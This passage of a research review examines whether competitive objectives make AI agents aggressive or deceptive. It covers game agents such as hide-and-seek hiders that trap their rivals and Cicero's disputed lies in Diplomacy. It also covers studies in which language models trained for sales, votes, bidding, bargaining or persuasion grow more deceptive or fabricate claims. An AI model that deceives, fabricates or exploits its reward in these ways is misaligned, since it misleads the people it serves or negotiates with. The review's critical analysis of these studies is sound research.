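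The two figures come from different problem sets. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 percent would have meant solving only about 9 percent of the rest.

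Mathematics has no opponent, and developers commonly train models on it by rewarding correct answers, so one model's success doesn't require another's failure. Competition between the companies may speed up their work, but it doesn't give the model a competitive objective. The best mathematicians do much more than answer questions that someone else has set, so a high score on a set of problems doesn't show that a model is better than they are. Still, few if any people could match that score across so many specialised fields, and the models didn't need a human rival to reach it.

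Gran Turismo is a closer comparison because the researchers used much the same learning method with and without a competitive reward. With the progress reward and its penalties, but no reward for beating anyone, the agent was faster than 95 percent of the players in a reference set within a day or two. After more than a week of further training, it beat three of the world's top drivers in time trials by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. The passing reward mattered for winning races, but the agent drove at superhuman speed without it.

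Ataraxos's designers used the same techniques to build a program for Hanabi, a card game in which all the players cooperate for a joint score, and it set a new record among programs. Here too, a competitive reward evidently isn't what makes the method work, though the record doesn't show that the program would cooperate well with people. All these cases involve a great deal of practice and a result that a computer can score with little computation.

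Competition has one practical advantage, because a system that plays against itself faces stronger opponents as it improves, whereas in mathematics somebody has to provide harder problems or build a program that does.

### How far the record applies beyond games

Researchers chose many of these games because the rules are clear, nobody disputes who won, and a computer can often play them far faster than people can. Straka and colleagues built a simulator that runs up to 42.8 million turns of Generals.io per second on a single processor. People take half a second per turn, so at that speed one second of simulation covers about 248 days of human play.

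Training takes much more effort when practice is slower. Gran Turismo runs only in real time, and Sophy needed more than 45,000 hours of driving, spread across many cars and consoles. Sony could train Ace partly in simulation, but the robot had to play increasingly skilled players to collect data on how they hit the ball. The team also had to keep correcting its models of the ball's flight and bounce.

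The record is probably biased towards success as well, because researchers and companies have more reason to publicise a win over a champion than a project that never got close. Match conditions can also favour the machine. OpenAI Five, for example, played a version of Dota 2 restricted to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

But AI now beats people at most of the games that once looked like exceptions. People expected hidden information to make Stratego too hard for AI, but a small team built a system that beat the game's best player on a budget of a few thousand dollars. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to extend to many decisions for which people can build a fast and accurate simulator. That seems reasonable given the record, and it makes having such a simulator the main condition for AI to surpass people.

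For business, politics or war, the hard part is making the simulator accurate. A company could run millions of simulated negotiations overnight, but if the simulated people were easier to bluff than real ones, the program would learn to beat them rather than real people. Wiener objected to training a machine on war games for a similar reason. The mathematics results share this bias, because FrontierMath consists of problems whose answers a computer can check. High scores there are weaker evidence about work that only people can judge, or whose results take years to appear.

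## Experiments: simulated agents under different objectives

In small simulated worlds, researchers can change the reward, the partner or the supply of resources while holding everything else fixed, and then compare how the agents behave. Such comparisons are mostly missing from the record of game-playing champions. Most of these experiments use agents far simpler than current AI systems, so they are poor evidence of what AI can now do, but better evidence of how particular changes in training affect behavior.

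### Scarce apples and a disabling beam

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built a game called Gathering for two agents. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while but earn no points. An agent's reward depends only on its own apples, so the objective is not strictly competitive. The researchers kept that objective and varied how fast apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out of the game.

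After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples were scarce or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less where apples were plentiful and removals were short. This is because removing a rival gains an agent more when apples are scarce. Suppose an agent can pick at most 10 apples in 100 steps. If only 10 grow, two agents get 5 each, but an agent that removes its rival gets all 10. If 20 grow, it picks 10 whether the rival is there or not, so firing gains it nothing.

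Most of the versions that posed a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, like the earlier example of two firms that each gain by cutting corners but would both do better if both were careful. Two aggressive agents kept removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never did.

Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents themselves. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards fired more, probably because firing takes time now and brings rewards only later. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of aiming at a moving rival. In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt prey and get a larger reward if both are close by when one catches it. Larger networks led to more cooperation in this game, because a joint hunt is harder to learn than a solitary one. So extra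 capacity helped agents learn whichever rewarding skill was harder, whether it was aggressive or cooperative.

These agents had tiny networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and each treated the other as part of its surroundings. They couldn't negotiate or agree on rules. The study measured aggression only by how often an agent fired while both agents were in play, which is very different from a drive to dominate.

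Later researchers turned games like this into standard tests. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses a related version, also called Gathering, in which apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, so greedy harvesting leaves less for everyone. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes and colleagues changed the reward to penalise some agents for unequal results, which helped groups to cooperate.

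### Hide-and-seek

Conflict in Gathering came from a shared supply of food, while OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment built it into the reward. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each moment, the hiders got +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. For the first 40 percent of each game, the seekers couldn't move and neither team scored.

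Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but the reward never mentioned objects. Through self-play they nevertheless went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
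5. After 380 million games in total, seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
6. Hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents could ride boxes only because the simulation let them push themselves along while standing on a box and holding it. Agents also exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and some hiders ran out of the play area behind boxes they carried as shields. Like the CoastRunners boat, the agents scored in ways their designers hadn't intended, although here the reward did measure success at the game.

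Baker and colleagues compared these competing agents with others rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The second group moved boxes a great deal when the researchers measured novelty only by the boxes' positions, but much less when novelty covered everything the agents could observe. Competition therefore gave agents a reason to learn about objects without anyone deciding in advance which objects mattered.

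But the same competitive reward didn't always lead to escalation. The agents reached all six stages with random walls, four without walls, and only two when there was also just one agent on each side. In some of these simpler worlds, hiders just ran away and used boxes as movable shields.

One variation bears directly on whether a competitive system would disable its rivals. The researchers scattered 50 pieces of food around the middle of the space. Seekers gained 3 points for each piece any of them collected, and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers still couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

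This is close to Russell's coffee robot example. Nobody rewarded the hiders for trapping the seekers, but it was an efficient way to keep them from the food. The rules made this easy because the seekers could not move for the first half of each game. When the researchers penalised hiders for going near the outer walls throughout the game, trapping the seekers was still worthwhile. The hiders learned to do it by pushing the seekers with a box, though learning took about twice as long.

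Skills learned in hide-and-seek carried over only weakly to other tasks. The researchers retrained the agents on five tests in the same simulated world and compared them with agents that had learned from exploration and agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tests, including one on building to a plan. They did slightly worse than the exploration agents at counting hidden objects, and they learned to build a shelter more slowly than agents that started from scratch, even though they had spent millions of games building shelters. The tests measured only skills, so they can't show whether an agent would keep trying to defeat others outside the game.

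DeepMind later trained agents on a much wider range of games, some competitive and some cooperative. According to *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the agents could then play games they had not trained on, including a form of hide-and-seek. A system may need that kind of variety before what it learns from competition transfers far beyond the original game.

### Cooking with copies and with people

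In the cooking game, the partner changes but the reward is still fully shared. In Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. Both get 20 points for each soup. The five kitchens pose different problems. In one, for example, the players move around a narrow ring and get in each other's way.

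The researchers trained some agents with copies of themselves, some within a population of other agents, and some with a model of human play. They used half of about 16 recorded games per kitchen to build that model, and the other half to build a separate model that stood in for people in simulated tests. Agents trained only with other agents scored very well together but struggled with the simulated human. Agents trained with a human model did much better with it.

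The researchers then paired each of 60 people with one type of agent. The agents trained with a human model scored significantly higher overall than either alternative. They did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and the researchers guessed that this was because real people had learned to work around the agents' habits.

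In the ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction. If a person came the other way, the agent kept bumping into them until the person gave way. The agent was rewarded for the team's score, though its behavior might have looked domineering to someone watching. It had never trained with a partner that moved differently, which is the same problem as in the earlier example of two players choosing sides in a corridor.

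Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The human model behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with it may have just prepared agents for more varied situations. They thought this unlikely because population training should also have made agents more adaptable, yet it didn't solve the problem. But later methods give the idea some support. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes Fictitious Co-Play, which needs no human data. It trains an agent with partners taken from several self-play runs and from different points in their training, so that they vary in skill and habits.

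Human data isn't a complete solution either. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that models trained to imitate recorded human games missed some of what people did in them. A good score with a simulated human is therefore weak evidence of a good score with a real one. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* trains a model that can produce many different partners, then adjusts it with small amounts of human data.

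*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) added an adversary that searches during training for simulated partners with whom the agent cooperates badly. The researchers tested the method with 40 people on two of the most complex kitchens. The competition between programs serves to make the agent a better partner for people, so competition during training need not produce an agent whose own objective is to beat anyone.

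### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game about war in Europe before 1914. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and then reveals them together. A unit often needs support from another to win a battle, and the support works only if the two orders match exactly. Players usually negotiate between turns, but in the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they can signal only through their moves.

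In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. They first tested it on a popular version of Diplomacy with only two players, France and Austria. Leading players of this version could practise against DORA without limit before the games that counted. DORA's average score over 26 games was 78 percent, after a statistical correction for luck.

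The minimax theorem would suggest this result for a two-player zero-sum game. But DORA, like KataGo, was not hard to exploit even though it was stronger than people. A program trained solely to beat DORA won about 90 percent of games against it, or 86 percent when DORA searched for extra moves during play.

They trained another DORA for all seven players with the same basic method. Equal players would score one seventh, or 14.3 percent, on average.

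| One player | Six opponents, all the same | The one player's average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot, a program trained on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| A program that began with human play and improved by self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| The same program | DORA | 3.2% |

A single SearchBot did very badly among six DORAs, so DORA wasn't simply weak. Each group seems to have learned its own conventions about whom to support and where to attack, and a player that didn't share them did badly. Even two training runs of DORA produced programs that were incompatible with each other. The game is zero-sum in both versions, so self-play became insufficient because of the added players, not because the reward was less competitive. SearchBot was only a stand-in for people, though, so these results are indirect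 evidence of how DORA would have done against people.

### A penalty for departing from human play

A program can learn human conventions by imitating people, but if it then trains for victory alone, it may abandon them. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced a way to keep it close to human play, by subtracting a penalty when its policy departs from that of a model trained to imitate people. In Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, player i's objective is

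ũᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λᵢ D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies, uᵢ is the expected game reward, and τᵢ is the imitation policy. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. It is zero if the two policies are identical. The number λᵢ sets how much a departure from human play costs.

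If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected reward. Suppose people make a familiar move 90 percent of the time and an unusual one 10 percent, but the familiar move has an expected reward of 0.3 and the unusual one 0.5.

| λ | How often the program makes the unusual move |
| --- | --- |
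| 1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 86% |
| 0.01 | More than 99.9% |

With a large λ, the program plays much like a person, and with a small λ, it plays mainly to win. If the imitation policy assigns a move zero probability, the program never makes it, however valuable the move is.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay* found that the penalty could improve play without making it less human. In chess and Go, programs with the penalty beat a pure imitation program in more than 85 percent of games and were better at predicting human moves. In no-press Diplomacy, one version predicted human moves as well as imitation did and won 1.4 times as often against leading programs.

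Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 program, Diplodocus, uses a range of values for λ when it models the other players, because some stick more closely to common human play than others. It uses a low value for its own moves so that it can search for strong replies to the human-like play it predicts. The researchers entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. Among participants who played more than two games, the two versions had the highest average scores.

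The penalty was meant to make the program better at competing with people, and it did. It didn't add those people's results to the program's objective. Cai and colleagues review methods that use the same mathematical term to train language models on human preferences. In those methods, τ is usually an earlier version of the model, and the penalty keeps training from moving the model too far from its earlier behaviour. Whether this makes a system safer depends on what the reference policy does, because a program that stays close to the behaviour of people who lie may lie too.

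### Cicero and the dispute over deception

Meta's researchers applied these ideas to the full game, in which players negotiate. Their program, Cicero, combined planning that accounted for how people play with a language model trained on messages from human games. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) reports 40 games in an anonymous online league. Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4 percent. It ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game. Cicero played well, but these results don't show that it was better than the best people.

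Meta designed Cicero to send messages that matched its planned moves, and described it as largely honest. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *AI deception*, a survey of examples from several systems. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they could attack.

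Part of the dispute is about what counts as deception. A separate survey, *AI Deception* (2025), defines it without requiring an intention to mislead. Roughly, a message is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. On this definition, a promise from Cicero is deceptive if it contradicts Cicero's plan at the time, but not just because Cicero later changes its plan. The reassurance to England looks deceptive on this definition, although proving it would require knowing what Cicero planned when it sent the message.

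Even if Cicero deceived people, it is hard to attribute this to its objective of winning. Its language model learned from Diplomacy players, who often mislead one another, so it might have produced misleading messages without any reward for winning. Separating these causes would require comparing Cicero with a similar program that had the same language training but a different objective.

Later work also suggests that Cicero's success came mainly from its choice of moves, not from deception. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) and found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with both deception and persuasion. A system could therefore beat people at a game about negotiation without being highly skilled at manipulating them.

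### Rewards in text adventures

Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied deception and power-seeking across many more situations in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* Their benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, consists of 134 text adventures with more than half a million scenes in total. The player reads a scene and picks an action from a list. Players earn points for achievements that the games' writers chose, which may or may not require bad conduct.

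The researchers used a language model to label what happens in each scene, including deception, harm to others, and gains in money, physical power or social influence. They compared each agent with one that picked actions at random, because even a random player will commit many crimes in a story about criminals.

Some agents learned to earn points through reinforcement learning, and others were language models that received instructions but no training on the games. Pan and colleagues found "some tension" between earning points and behaving ethically. To try to reduce bad conduct, they told the language models to act morally and gave the trained agents what they called an artificial conscience, which makes an action less attractive if a language model judges it harmful. These measures generally reduced harmful conduct and power-seeking, but the agents usually earned fewer points. Pan and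 colleagues concluded that agents could be both competent and moral.

Suppose an agent expects 10 points from a lie and 7 from telling the truth, and its artificial conscience subtracts 5 points from actions judged harmful. The lie is now worth 5, so the agent tells the truth and gives up 3 points. If the lie were worth 20 points before the penalty, the agent would still tell it. A larger penalty would stop more lies, but the agent would give up more points, and no penalty works if the conscience fails to detect a lie.

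These agents have no trained rival, and their reward doesn't depend on anyone else doing badly. The benchmark therefore tests whether pursuing points can lead to deception and power-seeking, but not whether competition increases those behaviors. The results also depend on how the stories' writers award points, since an agent trained on those points will learn to betray others if betrayal is rewarded.

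### What depends on the objective and what depends on the world

An experiment with the video game Pong comes closest to changing only the objective. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained pairs of agents under different scoring rules. The agents learned to score against each other when one gained from the other's miss, and to keep the ball in play as long as possible when both lost points for a miss. The paddles, ball and learning method were the same, so the reward must account for the difference in behavior.

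In Gathering, by contrast, the reward stays the same and a change in the world changes the agents' behavior. The earlier apple example can vary both the reward and the world. An agent can pick at most 10 apples in 100 steps, and either 10 or 20 grow in that time. The table shows what an agent gains by removing its rival for those 100 steps, ignoring the time it spends aiming.

| What the agent's reward measures | 10 apples grow | 20 apples grow |
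| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own apples | +5 | 0 |
| Its own apples minus the rival's | +10 | +10 |
| Both agents' apples together | 0 | −10 |

An agent that counts only its own apples has a reason to attack when food is scarce and none when it is plentiful. With a competitive reward, plenty makes no difference, because every apple the rival doesn't get is worth as much as one the agent picks. With a shared reward, removing the other agent never helps and can do harm. (The figures are for a single removal, and a rival that could retaliate would make attacking less attractive in every case.)

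A competitive objective therefore removes one of the conditions that would otherwise keep agents peaceful. The agents' capabilities still matter, since hiders with a competitive reward could trap the seekers only because they had boxes and the time to use them.

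## Experiments: language models trained to win

Unlike the agents in Gathering and hide-and-seek, language models can compete by telling people things. Since 2025, researchers have trained them to win customers, votes, bargains and simple games, and some have also measured how the training affected the models' honesty.

### Competing for customers, votes and clicks

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to please an audience: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics products, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay truthful. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

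OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas. The model being trained wrote two messages for each source text, and each persona commented on both and picked one.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message that most personas picked, discarded the other, and trained the model to make the winner more likely. The quantity that this training reduces, called the loss, is

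L_RFT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m_y | a)],

where a is the source text, m_y is the winning message together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and π_θ(m_y | a) is the probability that a model with settings θ produces them. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the personas' comments:

L_TFB(θ) = L_RFT(θ) − λ E[Σᵢ log π_θ(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)].

Here tᵢ is persona i's comment on the messages m₁ and m₂, the sum runs over all 20 personas, and λ is the weight on this extra task, which El and Zou set to 1. Unlike a bare choice, a comment can show which part of a pitch worked.

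Each trained model then competed against its untrained version before the same kind of audience. A model that had learned nothing would win 50 percent of the time.

| Task | Model | Win rate after rejection fine-tuning | Win rate after text feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% |
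| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% |

A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of misaligned behaviour. The next table gives the share of messages in which it found each kind.

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresenting a product | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
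| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
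| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Eighteen of the 20 rates were higher after training than before. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a social media post about a bombing, a trained model gave the death toll as 80, while the article reported at least 78.

The results look more dramatic in the paper's abstract, where El and Zou report that a 7.5 percent boost in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The first figure is in percentage points above an even split, and the second is a relative change. In percentage points, Qwen's win rate rose by 7.5 and its disinformation rate by 3.1. Llama also won more often in the same task, but its disinformation rate fell by more than a quarter.

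The abstract also combines results from different models and methods. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales, from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama with text feedback. The rise with rejection fine-tuning was only 5.7 percent. For elections, the 4.9 percent gain in votes came from Llama, but the increases of 22.3 percent in disinformation and 12.5 percent in populism came from Qwen. El and Zou kept these pairings in the abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

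Some of the changes are also very small in absolute terms. If there was one pitch per test product, Qwen's 57 percent relative increase in misrepresentation would be a rise from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, and Qwen gained almost no sales from it. El and Zou averaged three runs of the GPT-4o check, which reduces noise in the checking but does not show how much the results would vary if they retrained the models. They compared the check with human judgement on 20 examples of each behaviour and found good agreement for most behaviours. Only ten of the 20 examples for each behaviour were negative, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent, which matters when the behaviour is that rare. Still, the changes are consistent enough in direction that chance is unlikely to explain them all, and most of the increases reappeared when El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic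 profiles.

### What made the messages worse

Choosing winners should produce some increase in invented facts. Suppose 2 percent of messages contain an invented fact, and these messages beat the others 60 percent of the time. Then about 2.4 percent of the winners contain one. If messages with invented facts always won, the share would be just under 4 percent, so choosing the better of two messages can at most double it.

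Qwen's disinformation rate on social media more than doubled with rejection fine-tuning. If its training messages contained disinformation about as often as its test messages did, copying the messages the audience picked can't account for the whole rise. Qwen may have learned to write more specifically, which gave it more details to get wrong. Or the fine-tuning may have made it more careless regardless of which messages the audience picked.

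El and Zou can't tell these explanations apart, because they didn't train any models on a different objective. A model trained on messages picked at random would have shown how much of the change came from the fine-tuning itself. One trained on the more accurate message of each pair would have shown whether the same method can improve honesty. The wider claim also needs such a comparison, because without one nobody can say how much of the harm comes from competition.

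The experiment also has messages compete with each other, with people or simulated people as the judges. Developers commonly train ordinary assistants in a similar way, by having people or a model pick the better of two answers, so the results may reflect training on approval as much as market competition. The personas simulated by GPT-4o-mini could not look up a product or remember being cheated by a seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the misaligned behaviour.

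### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

A model can also adapt to competition without retraining. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while a senior one needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, so each has a reason to lie. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who compared their statements with the facts.

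Each agent rewrote its own instructions once, after reviewing a session of bidding and drawing a lesson from it. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. When the instructions did not mention deception, the agents' win rates rose from 2–10 percent to 20–48 percent. The share of turns with a false claim rose for every model, from 64 to 78 percent for GPT-5.

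The agents were already lying before they revised anything, probably because the scenarios were built so that no honest bidder could satisfy the client. They made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions before revision and in 90 to 98 percent afterwards. Revision made lying more frequent within a session, but Ying and colleagues describe deception as emerging spontaneously from this process.

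The baseline, which comes from sessions in which each bidder spoke once, is also hard to interpret. The client was told to name one of the two bidders as the winner, yet the reported win rates are at most 12 percent for the first bidders and 8 percent for the second. In a session with one turn, the share of turns with a false claim should equal the share of sessions with one, but for Qwen the figures are 52 and 88 percent. Some of the apparent gain from revision may therefore come from how the researchers measured the starting point.

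The researchers also steered some agents towards honesty and others towards deception, and compared them with agents that received no guidance. This test covered three models and ten scenarios. All the agents were allowed to misrepresent themselves. Agents guided towards honesty could still do very well, and Gemini won every contract with that guidance. The researchers also tried the revised strategies in nine new scenarios, where Qwen won all of them with the deceptive strategy and two thirds with the honest one. They base their claim that deception generalises better on this result.

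The "honest" agents still made false claims in about 40 percent of turns. Gemini and Kimi averaged more than five distinct false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for the unguided agents. The comparison is therefore between two groups that both lied but had different instructions.

Without guidance, Gemini's written reflections included an explicit choice to deceive in 80 percent of turns, so many of the false claims were not simple mistakes. In some reflections, agents described the lies as "bluffing" or as necessary to follow the instruction to win. But these agents had permission to lie, so their reflections can't show that competition alone overcame a rule against lying.

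### Bargaining for profit

In the experiment that comes closest to training a model to beat a person across a table, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had models haggle over groceries. The seller has a lowest acceptable price, v_S, and the buyer a highest one, v_B, which is always greater. In each round, both make an offer and send a message. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint, p. A seller's reward is

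(p − v_S) / (v_B − v_S),

and a buyer's is (v_B − p) / (v_B − v_S). Both get zero if they never agree.

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $1 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay up to $2. At $1.50 each gains $0.50, and at $1.90 the seller gains $0.90 and the buyer $0.10. Both benefit from reaching a deal, but once a deal is certain, bargaining over the price is zero-sum. If demanding $1.90 means that only 60 percent of deals go through, the seller still averages $0.54, which is better than $0.50. The buyer's average falls from $0.50 to $0.06, and their combined gain falls from $1 to $0.60. A seller trained on its own profit should therefore learn to accept some failed deals.

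The researchers first tested five models without extra training. When only one side knew both prices, GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rated that side's honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 2 means withholding information without lying and 4 means full openness. The misleading statements didn't help. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a seller who knew the buyer's limit, the buyer still got 70 percent of the gains from trade. Game theory predicts that the better-informed side should get most of the gains.

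They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on profit, with two versions of the algorithm. Training only the buyer lowered prices by about 0.45 of the gap between v_S and v_B in the setting it had trained on, and the buyer's honesty score fell by up to 0.35 points. Training only the seller raised prices by 0.35 or 0.47 of the gap, depending on the algorithm, and the seller's honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer typically bought at a loss.

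Training one model to play both sides against itself moved prices in the seller's favour instead of towards an even split, and fewer deals went through. The total gain fell by up to 14% of what was available when one side had better information. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 to 0.43. The buyer needed to become more wary in response, but it became slightly more trusting. Self-play is not guaranteed to produce a good result in a general-sum game, and in this one it made the pair worse off than before training.

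Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that deception emerged from the pursuit of profit alone. It emerged even though the training included a term that kept the model close to its original policy, like the penalty that kept Diplomacy programs close to human play. Such a term can do little for honesty if the original policy is already misleading, as it was for the models they tested without training. It is less clear whether the trained agents lied more. In one of the researchers' examples, the messages stayed bland and polite while the offers became more extreme. A judge may mark a seller down for honesty because it asks far more than its minimum, when it has only become a harder bargainer.

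This study also lacks a group with a different objective, although one would be easy to add. If both agents were rewarded for their total gain, a deal would earn the same reward at any price, so neither would have a reason to mislead the other about its limit. The agents also never met the same partner twice and couldn't get a bad reputation, so the experiment left out one of the main things that keep real sellers honest.

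### Persuading real people

A model trained to persuade has no opponent, but people still judge it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants with people who had no such conversation.

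Researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was to fine-tune a model on about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations. The other was to use a reward model, a separate program trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the language model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect.

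| Method, on two open Llama models | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying successful conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Picking replies with a reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

With the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B shifted opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. For models that their developers had already trained extensively, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average.

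The loss of accuracy appears to be a side effect. The most persuasive conversations tended to contain the most factual claims, and the more claims a model made, the more it tended to get wrong. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. If this is right, training a model with a reward that neither favours lies nor penalises mistakes can still make it less truthful.

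The number of claims explains only part of the reward model's effect. Across the prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The reward model added about 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for only 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the rest must have come from other features of the replies.

A similar explanation may fit Qwen's social media posts in El and Zou's experiment. But copying successful messages made El and Zou's models less accurate in most cases, while copying successful conversations made Hackenburg and colleagues' models more accurate. One possible reason is that many of those conversations came from GPT-4o, so the Llama models were learning from a stronger model, whereas El and Zou's models learned from their own output.

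Persuasion also reduced accuracy when nobody was competing, which suggests that the problem in El and Zou's study may come more from the judge than from the rival. A reward based on what an audience believes or prefers doesn't account for what the audience can't check. Competition could still make this worse by putting developers at a disadvantage if their models don't exploit that gap.

The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation. People who choose to talk to an AI may still leave sooner than paid participants, which Hackenburg and colleagues consider an important practical limit on AI's influence.

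### Zero-sum games as exercise for reasoning

Other researchers train language models to win because they expect the models to get better at something else as a result. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), models played tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. All three games are zero-sum, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and training made the reasoning and moves that led to wins more likely.

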